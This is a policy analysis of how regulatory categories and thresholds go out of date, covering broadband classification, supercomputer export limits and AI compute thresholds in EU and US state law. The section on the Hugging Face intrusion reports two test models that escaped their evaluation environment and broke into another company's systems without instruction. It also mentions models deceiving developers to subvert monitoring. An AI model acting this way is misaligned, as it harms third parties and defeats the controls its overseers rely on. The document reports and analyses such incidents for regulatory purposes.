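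Computer II, decided in 1980, sorted services instead of machines into two categories. A basic service, such as a telephone call, only transmitted information. Any service that did more was enhanced, even if it just let a subscriber look up stored information. Computer III kept these categories but changed how the FCC put them into practice.

Congress adopted the division in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. A "telecommunications service" sends information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. An "information service" offers a capability for actions such as storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the categories are mutually exclusive. Only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier.

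### How broadband combined the two functions

In the late 1990s more than 90% of households with Internet access used dial-up. A telephone company carried the call to an Internet provider, which typically owned no lines of its own. The FCC could therefore classify each company separately. In 1998 it classified Internet access as an information service and DSL, a faster way to send data over a telephone line, as a telecommunications service. None of the companies that commented disagreed, according to *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), an opinion by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that recounts this history.

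Cable companies then sold Internet access over lines they owned. In 2002 the FCC ruled that the line and the access together were a single information service, and the Supreme Court upheld this in the Brand X case of 2005. All the justices accepted that Internet access, apart from the line, was an information service. They disagreed about whether a cable company also "offered" transmission to its customers or merely used it to deliver the Internet. The Court found "offer" ambiguous and deferred to the FCC under the Chevron doctrine, by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It added that the FCC could change its interpretation if it justified doing so.

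The FCC wanted net neutrality rules, which stop broadband providers from blocking or slowing the websites their customers visit. An appeals court held that it could impose such rules only on common carriers, so the FCC now had a reason to classify broadband providers as common carriers.

| FCC decision | Service | Classification | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Dial-up Internet access | Information | No ruling |
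| 1998 | DSL line, without Internet access | Telecommunications | No ruling |
| 2002 | Cable broadband | Information | Upheld in 2005 |
| 2015 | Broadband | Telecommunications | Upheld in 2016 |
| 2017 | Broadband | Information | Upheld in 2019 |
| 2024 | Broadband | Telecommunications | Struck down in 2025 |

The last three decisions followed changes of president. Engineers had created the ambiguity by combining two functions, but later administrations used it to argue about how much to regulate broadband.

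### What the courts settled

In June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest order, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright. The Sixth Circuit therefore had to find for itself the best reading of the 1996 Act. It relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". The judges reasoned that a broadband provider offers an information service by giving customers the ability to retrieve what Netflix or Google has stored, even if it stores and processes nothing itself.

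The FCC objected that this would turn telephone calls into information services, since a caller can retrieve information from a friend. The Sixth Circuit replied that "information" in the Act means something recorded, and that a telephone company only transmits what the speakers create. Voicemail may be an information service, but it is an extra that doesn't change how the telephone service is classified. This is a sensible answer for telephones, but it requires a judge to decide which parts of a service are core and which are extras, which was also the difficulty with cable broadband.

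Mobile broadband raised a different question, which was whether it connected with "the public switched network". A 1993 law made any mobile service that did so a common carrier, and it let the FCC define the term by regulation. The FCC had extended its definition from telephone numbers to Internet addresses. The court rejected the extension because it read "the" as referring to one particular network, the telephone network, and said the FCC could not change that original meaning to adapt to new technology. So even an express power to define a term may not let an agency update it very far.

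The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Sixth Circuit Denies Rehearing in Net Neutrality Challenge*, 2025). That August, the groups that had defended the order decided not to seek Supreme Court review (Free Press, *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review*, 2025). Internet access was back in the category the FCC had chosen for it in 1998. The litigation also established that judges, not the FCC, make the final decision on such categories unless Congress amends the Act. It didn't settle whether the country should have net neutrality. California, Washington and New York have their own rules, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC probably can't override them.

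### Defining a supercomputer by a number

The export rules seemed to avoid such arguments by setting a numerical limit. The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers, and from 1991 the Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for machines above a certain rating, which varied by country. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives most of the limits for a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the jump in 2002.

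| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |

For civilian users, the limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The government based it largely on which computers would soon be on sale. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a machine with eight newer processors and a rating of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year, so the president set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

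The law also required the president, when he raised the limit, to tell Congress about every potential military use of the newly freed machines and how each would affect national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that a government-sponsored study had identified up to the new limit, and didn't assess the effect of any of them. Two years later, GAO concluded that the 2002 increase was also "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

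GAO's criticism was fair, but if anyone could buy a computer in a shop, a licence requirement would burden American exporters without denying the machine to anybody.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limits applied to single computers. By May 1999, according to an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, people had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the software was free or easy to buy. GAO's report includes a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India. Lawrence Livermore, a national weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

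A cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built machines that also divided work among many processors, and it was harder to operate than to build. Some problems can't be split into parts that run side by side, so a country that needed to solve them still had to import a conventional supercomputer. GAO's sources thought controls on those machines could still work.

The MTOPS rating was also becoming less useful as a measure of performance. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. By 1997 experts had found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Adding up the ratings of the processors in a cluster was even less accurate. Twenty processors rated at 3,500 MTOPS each deliver less than 70,000 MTOPS together,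 because they spend part of their time distributing the work and waiting for each other's results.

GAO collected twelve alternatives and found a difficulty with most of them. Regulators could count processors, but engineers didn't agree on what a processor was. They could use a standard benchmark, but designers could build machines to get around it. Tying the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers would keep it up to date but, like most of the alternatives, would not address clusters. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to study the options. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying similar issues, but neither supplied evidence when GAO asked for it.

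### The replacement metric

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. In its rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, admitted that the old unit could no longer distinguish a rare supercomputer from a collection of cheap processors. Ordinary chips had gained circuits for sound and video, and counting those circuits' simple operations could double a machine's apparent scientific power.

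The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by the type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed, added up over all processors,

with speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The licence limit was 0.75. A vector machine therefore reached it at 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

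This was a better proxy, because vector machines mattered more for national security and few companies made them. The Bureau also gave up trying to control computers that anybody could assemble and concentrated on those it could still withhold. It chose the limit partly because China already had clusters of ordinary machines on the list of the 500 fastest computers. The new limit didn't last long either. Countries that coordinate their export controls agreed in December 2009 to raise it, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

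The change of unit left some old assumptions in place. One minor anti-terrorism control still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, a personal computer chip from the 1980s. Officials converted the limit by applying the new formula to the 386 and rounding up, without asking whether a limit at that level still had a purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found that officials raising the main limit had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS figure in a section on processing licences.

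### Why rules lose their connection to technology

Legal scholars have tried to explain such failures in general terms. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, identifies four problems that new technology creates for law. People may want a special law for the technology. They may be unsure how existing law applies to it. Existing rules may cover too much or too little. Finally, a rule may become obsolete because the conduct it governs has disappeared, the reason for it no longer holds, or enforcement has become too expensive.

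Broadband is mainly a case of uncertainty, because a new thing can fit more than one old category. Bennett Moses gives the older example of the railway, which courts could treat as a landowner, a common carrier or the operator of a dangerous machine. The MTOPS limits instead covered too little once people built clusters, and too much once fast chips became common. Bennett Moses argues that this mismatch differs from ordinary bad drafting, because legislators often accept an imprecise rule for its simplicity but can't have weighed the errors caused by an invention they didn't foresee.

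Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, describes the problem as a loss of "regulatory connection". He distinguishes cases where a rule's words no longer describe the technology from cases where the technology raises doubts about the values behind the rule. In the broadband dispute, better definitions in 1996 might have spared the courts some work, but Americans would still have disagreed about net neutrality. The supercomputer rules failed mostly because their descriptions of machines went out of date.

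### The case for neutral wording and its limits

A common remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which specifies results instead of particular devices. It treats competing technologies fairly, and the law should need fewer amendments. Bennett Moses tests the idea with a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A neutral version would require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road, using any brakes that can do so.

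But the neutral version still relies on the assumption that cars protect people by stopping. A car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit might fail the test while being safer than cars that pass. Legislators could avoid the assumption by requiring everyone to "act so as to preserve human life", but no manufacturer could tell from this what to build. Making a rule less specific to a device makes it more durable but less useful as an instruction.

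The 1996 Act is a real statute with the same weakness. It uses neutral wording, defining a telecommunications service "regardless of the facilities used", but its definitions worked smoothly only while different companies sold the line and the Internet access. The AI compute thresholds are similarly neutral about a model's design, but they rest on the assumption that a model gets its abilities from its own training.

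Bennett Moses concludes that no single statute can stay neutral for long and that the whole legal system has to adapt. Legislators should set fairly general goals, expert agencies should fill in the details, and judges should read rules in light of their purpose. Much of this depended on Chevron, which let agencies resolve ambiguities quickly. The drawback, as broadband showed, is that an agency with the flexibility to adapt a category to new technology can also change it to suit a new president. Since Loper Bright, American agencies have had less room to do either.

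*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and rejects special laws for new technologies. It argues that such laws entrench established companies and suppress experiments, and that judges can already handle new technologies with the general tools of the common law, which they develop case by case. The leftover 386 limit is good evidence for its claim that special laws are brittle. But a common-law court usually needs an injured person who can sue, and no private lawsuit would have kept a supercomputer from a foreign weapons laboratory.

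### What carries over to AI

The broadband dispute resembles the uncertainty about where a model ends and an AI system begins. The EU is in a better position than the FCC was because the EU's categories aren't mutually exclusive, so a dispute about the boundary needn't decide whether a company has any substantial duties.

Computer clusters resemble the AI case less closely. Linking ordinary computers reliably produced more computing power, but linking weak models often doesn't produce a strong one. Better algorithms are a closer parallel, because they let a developer get a powerful model from modest compute, much as clusters let a buyer get a powerful computer from modest parts.

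The rules also differ in purpose. Export controls protect a lead over other countries, so it made sense to raise the limit as fast computers became common. But a dangerous model is no safer because many companies offer one, so the export rules of the 1990s are a poor precedent for raising a safety threshold just because many models now exceed it.

AI also changes faster. If the compute needed to match an AI model falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 27-fold change would take 22 months. The MTOPS limit took six years to rise by that much. The legal dispute over broadband could last two decades because the service stayed much the same. Even the quickest round of that dispute, from the FCC's order in April 2024 to the ruling in January 2025, took eight months, during which the compute needed to match an AI model would fall by a factor of about three.

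The largest difference is that software is much easier to copy. A supercomputer is a large object that needs a manufacturer, a shipment and often a support contract. In 2000 the industry put sales of specialised supercomputers at around 300 a year. The United States could make an exporter submit a security plan signed by the buyer and report on the machine after delivery. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model.

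Most of the experts GAO interviewed thought that software sold or shared for general use could not be controlled, and that the only controllable programs were those their owners already kept secret for military or commercial reasons. Closed AI models today are in much the same position as those secret programs, as long as their developers keep the weights from leaking.

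## Revising thresholds and adding criteria

Legislators can keep an outdated category and update it. They can change the compute threshold, for example from 10^25 to 10^26, or index it so that it rises automatically with the largest training runs. They can also add other criteria, such as test scores or the number of users, or let an authority include a dangerous model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it. A new or indexed threshold still depends on compute ranking models correctly. Extra criteria and individual decisions depend on this less, but they are harder for developers to predict.

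### The EU's powers

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a regulation the Commission writes under a power the legislators gave it. The European Parliament or the Council can veto the change within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission had not used this power by December 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold either. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real".

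The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it could add to the compute total |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Little, since compute already depends on it |
| Quality or size of the training data | Credit for good data, which can make up for less compute |
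| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | A rough check when the developer's own count is doubtful |
| Types of input and output, including biological sequences | Attention to specialised dangers |
| Benchmarks and tests, including autonomy and access to tools | The most direct evidence of ability |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | How many businesses a failure could affect |
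| Number of registered end-users | How many people a failure could affect |

The Annex doesn't say how to weigh its criteria or what score a model must reach, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. It could designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 mainly on its test results, even though the model used about a third of the threshold compute. The Annex's mention of biological sequences is of limited use, because the Commission would first have to show that a model such as Evo 2 is general-purpose.

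A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but it must give new reasons. As ordinary models cross the threshold, more providers will have a good case for the exception, and it may become routine.

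Rebuttal is likely to work better than designation, because a provider has a strong reason to argue that its model is harmless if it is above the threshold, but no reason to volunteer a dangerous model below it. The Commission or the scientists have to notice the dangerous model themselves. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. A designation should appear on the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish, but a successful rebuttal may never become public, because the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the provider's arguments.

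### The study for the Joint Research Centre

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to maintain the threshold. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the views are their own. One of them, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute as a first filter.

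One proposal would count all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, and allow exclusions only on clear criteria. Anyone who wants to leave something out would have to justify it, which should help when developers invent a new training method. Its proponents warn, however, that any definition gives developers a reason to design models that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

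To measure the total, they would have developers report two estimates. One uses the number of parameters and tokens, as in the rule of thumb above. The other uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed reached × training time.

The first method gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. On 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, training should take about 65 days. If the training run occupied the cluster for 130 days, the developer would need to explain the difference.

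Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better algorithms.

They saw better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities. They also saw reasons to raise it, since society may learn to defend itself against a capability and a regulator can test only a limited number of models. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also wanted the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become.

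The proposed threshold is now out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, so the EU would no longer presume that they had high-impact capabilities and would have to designate them one at a time. The researchers' proposal for frequent reviews is less dated. They had warned that the field was changing quickly and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

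Policymakers still have to decide whether a threshold should identify the first models to reach a new scale, so that officials learn what is coming, or cover every model at a given level of capability.

### Fixed and relative thresholds compared

Suppose the largest training run in year 0 uses 10^26 FLOP and the legal threshold is 10^25. The largest run grows fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold, which is near the slow end of the published estimates. Legislators could leave the threshold fixed. They could keep it at a tenth of the largest known run, an example that Erben and colleagues give. Or they could lower it each year to keep capability constant. After t years the three thresholds are

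fixed: 10^25

relative: 10^25 × 4^t

constant capability: 10^25 / 3^t.

| Year | Largest run | Fixed | Relative | Constant capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

A model trained in year 2 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches a year-0 model trained with nine times as much, or 1.8 × 10^26, because algorithms improved over the two years. That is more compute than anyone used in year 0. The fixed threshold covers the year-2 model, but the relative one doesn't. Another model, trained in year 2 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, matches a year-0 model trained with 2.7 × 10^25. All three rules would have covered that year-0 model when it came out, but only the constant-capability rule covers the year-2 model that matches it.

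The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast more than a hundred models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, but they expect a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to cover only about 15 new models a year. This threshold suits a regulator who wants an early look at the most advanced models. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would be better served by the constant-capability threshold, but by year 3 that threshold has fallen almost to the level at which the EU presumes that a model is general-purpose, and it would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless.

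A relative threshold also depends on what other companies do. If one company used 10^27 FLOP to train a mediocre model, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and no longer cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although nothing about them had changed. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using the trend across several frontier models. Even then, the regulator needs to know how much compute those models used. If it relied on public estimates, which Kaplan says are typically too high for Claude, it would set the threshold too high.

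### California's annual recommendations

California's legislators considered a power like the Commission's and then removed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the committee listed the removal of this power among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

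The state's Department of Technology must now recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August.

The instructions for this review, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, favour another compute threshold over test scores, which fit badly with the law's preference for definitions that are simple, verifiable and can be applied early. The department must also try to keep the term "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier", which suggests a relative threshold. If Congress or a federal agency adopts its own definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

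The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the statute as designed to evolve, and treats the review as a safeguard against covering too many developers as computing improves. This description is generous, because the legislature can ignore the review's recommendations. Orrick also considers only growth in the number of covered models, whereas Anthropic's figures show that capable models can drop below the threshold. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the law he signed a year later gives no official the power to keep it up to date.

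### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, although *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's law didn't require the company to do so.

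Anthropic co-founder McCandlish has said that a 2026 state review found that the 10^26 threshold alone left incidents like this one out of scope. He probably means the report that California's Government Operations Agency produced in November, since the Department of Technology's recommendations aren't due until January. SB 53's narrow definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report is also part of the problem.

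| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
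| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The category in the last row comes closest to covering the incident. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, and the evaluation was meant to test hacking, not escape. But a lawyer could dispute whether they used deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The other three categories wouldn't apply even if both models had taken 10^27 operations to train. California needs to lower its compute threshold and also broaden its definition of incidents. A lower threshold alone would not have made this incident clearly reportable, and if the next model to escape took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the current threshold would exclude it however broadly incidents were defined.

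The legislature created part of this gap by limiting certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, in the same round of changes that removed the Attorney General's power. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This proposal would cover the Hugging Face case without requiring an injury. But because it would apply to "frontier models", the current definition's 10^26 threshold would still limit it.

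The governor commissioned the November report in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) and asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control, but did not ask about the compute threshold. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends more incident reporting, state standards for all AI companies, and letting the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. The proposals listed in the announcement do not include a new compute threshold. If the standards do apply to all AI companies, the basic ones would need no threshold, but the state would still need some way to decide whether a company with two employees must pay for independent testing at every stage of development.

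### The proposed federal threshold of 10^25

A draft bill under discussion in Washington would set a lower threshold, treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised the bill, which he said Anthropic had written. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

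Anthropic wants the threshold to apply to large developers, and its own figures make a good case for a number below 10^26.

Sacks is right that startups could reach 10^25 FLOP. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour used earlier for the EU threshold of 10^23, a run of that size costs about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A company that uses 10^24 today and quadruples its training compute every year will reach 10^25 in 20 months. "Most of Silicon Valley" is harder to believe, since most startups build on other companies' models and train nothing close to that size.

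The rest of the dispute depends on the bill's other clauses, which Sacks doesn't quote in his reported warning. If the main duties also require high revenue, as California's heavier tier does, a small company could exceed 10^25 without taking them on. If compute alone triggers them, the objection is strong. The bill also has to specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train it. If so, every startup that adapts an open model above 10^25 could become a frontier developer, and Sacks's prediction would look much less exaggerated. A relative threshold would protect startups as computing gets cheaper, but it would also exempt efficient models like Anthropic's.

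### Who should be able to move the threshold

California's procedure is slow. A bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, as Felix Moses notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), and making it take effect sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, it will probably apply from January 2028. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed to match a given model will fall sixfold between those dates. During the EU's three-month veto period, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6, although the Commission also needs time to draft the change.

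The legislature may act sooner than its procedure suggests. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the November recommendations, starting in January.

Slow revision at least gives developers some certainty. They plan large training runs months ahead, and a new threshold could take effect while a company is halfway through one. An authority can mostly avoid this problem by applying the new threshold only to runs that start after a stated date. Designation is harder to predict, because a company may learn of it only after releasing the model. Published criteria and a chance to reply would help, and a company whose model matches the best in the world has some reason to expect designation.

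Moving the threshold is also a political choice, because it determines which companies have to pay for safety work. In California elected legislators make that choice. If they do nothing, the old number stays in force, so opponents of a change only have to delay it. In Europe the Commission's new number takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so elected politicians have a veto but can't block a change by doing nothing.

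Lobbyists can influence either procedure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. If the Attorney General had kept the power to adjust the definition, companies would have lobbied the Attorney General instead, probably with less publicity. An official can also use this power to raise a threshold, as American presidents repeatedly did with the supercomputer limits. Legislators could reduce this risk by allowing changes only within a stated range and requiring the official to publish the evidence for each.

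*Trust but Verify* expects California's early decisions about which companies to cover to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. For a law about catastrophic risk, a power to designate individual models would probably help more than a new threshold. California would have to lower its current threshold almost thirtyfold to cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which would also bring in many harmless models. With a designation power, the state could add only the model it was concerned about.

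## Regulating the developer instead of the model

Regulators who change a compute threshold or designate models one at a time still have to decide which models to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead. A feature of the company, such as its research spending, would trigger the duties, which would cover the company's risky work as a whole. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office and now works at OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify*.

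### A trigger based on research spending

The paper's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research is covered if it is meant to produce models that learn from large and varied data and handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and legislators could count spending on compute alone.

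A billion dollars is a high limit. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, so a billion dollars would pay for almost nine such runs.

A threshold based on a company's total research spending avoids some of the problems with counting training compute. Developers restart failed runs from a saved copy, generate training data with other models, and try methods that turn out to be useless. Total research spending includes all of this work. Legislators who use a compute threshold have to decide whether each activity counts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to decide differently.

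They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. By contrast, an analysis on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

American regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Many rules for banks depend instead on features of the bank, such as its size, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, since a widely used model faces new attacks all the time and its safety depends on how the company monitors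 it.

Some dangers also don't belong to any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithm and train its own models with it, or an employee could sabotage a company's monitoring. A company might run dozens of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. Or it might have a highly autonomous model that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two together would be more dangerous than either alone.

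The paper describes a range of possible duties for developers without choosing among them. Under the lightest rules, companies would disclose how they train and test models and how they guard against insiders. They might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors. The strictest option would have the government license and inspect laboratories as it does nuclear power plants.

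Even light duties would differ from those in a model-based law. A company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and on big decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned or merged model is new, the question behind the EU's one-third rule.

The claim about slow change is convincing when applied to the list of leading companies, but not when applied to what other companies can do. If research costs fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate training compute requirements do, about sixfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $167 million next year and $28 million the year after. A fixed spending threshold would then miss a growing number of capable developers. Like a relative compute threshold, it is more useful to a government that wants to monitor the frontier than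 to one worried about a fixed level of danger.

### What the state laws already do

California, New York and Illinois already regulate AI based on both the model and the company that develops it. Some duties apply to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, while others apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core requirements the three laws share. It argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

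| Duty | Test | States |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Compute | All three |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Compute | All three |
| Published safety framework | Compute and revenue | All three |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Compute and revenue | All three |
| Registration with the state | Compute and revenue | New York and Illinois |
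| Yearly independent audit | Compute and revenue | Illinois, from 2028 |

SB 53 imposes no duty based on revenue alone, so a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under it unless it also has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Revenue matters a great deal once a company passes that compute test. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations fall only on large developers. Small developers must still publish a transparency report, but the law firm ZwillGen says the required facts are fairly basic, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the developer.

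The heavier duties partly concern the company. In Illinois, the safety framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using frontier models in-house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of hybrid, in which a model triggers duties that extend to the company's conduct, as a sensible intermediate step, but it keeps the weaknesses of the compute trigger.

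Revenue is also a poor substitute for research spending when a company has no product yet. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before selling anything. It would have only the lighter duties in all three states, although its spending would easily exceed the paper's limit.

### Four hypothetical developers

The table compares a model-only rule that uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company-only rule based on the $1 billion sample, and the state laws, which combine the two approaches.

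| Developer | Model rule | Company rule | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich firm with efficient models: $20 billion revenue, $10 billion on general AI research, largest model 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small firm with a powerful model: $40 million revenue, $400 million on research, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| Large firm with only narrow products: $50 billion revenue, $3 billion on fraud detection and delivery routes, largest model 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
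| Foreign open-weight developer: $300 million revenue, $1.5 billion on research, largest model 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, if the law applies abroad | Not covered |

The combination covers only one of the four, and only with the lighter duties, because a company has to pass the compute test before its revenue matters. The states could instead separate the tests, giving the lighter duties to anyone with a model above 10^26 operations and the heavier ones to anyone with a large research budget. This would put the rich firm under the heavier duties and leave the small firm under the lighter ones. But a small firm that trained a dangerous model efficiently, with 8 × 10^25 operations and $200 million, would still meet neither test. A regulator would have to look at what the model can do to cover that firm.

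The narrow firm falls outside the company rule only because the sample statute counts research on general models. A rule based on revenue, or on all AI spending, would cover it. The company rule therefore still depends on the distinction between narrow and general AI, but applies it to research budgets. If the firm started using general language models to investigate fraud, its lawyers and the regulator could disagree about how much of the $3 billion counted as research on general models.

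Foreign developers are the hardest case in practice. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, Illinois's law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state. That would include a foreign company that sells customers in Chicago access to a frontier model. But a foreign company that only publishes weights could argue that the American hosts operate the model, and it may have no American assets to seize if it ignores a fine.

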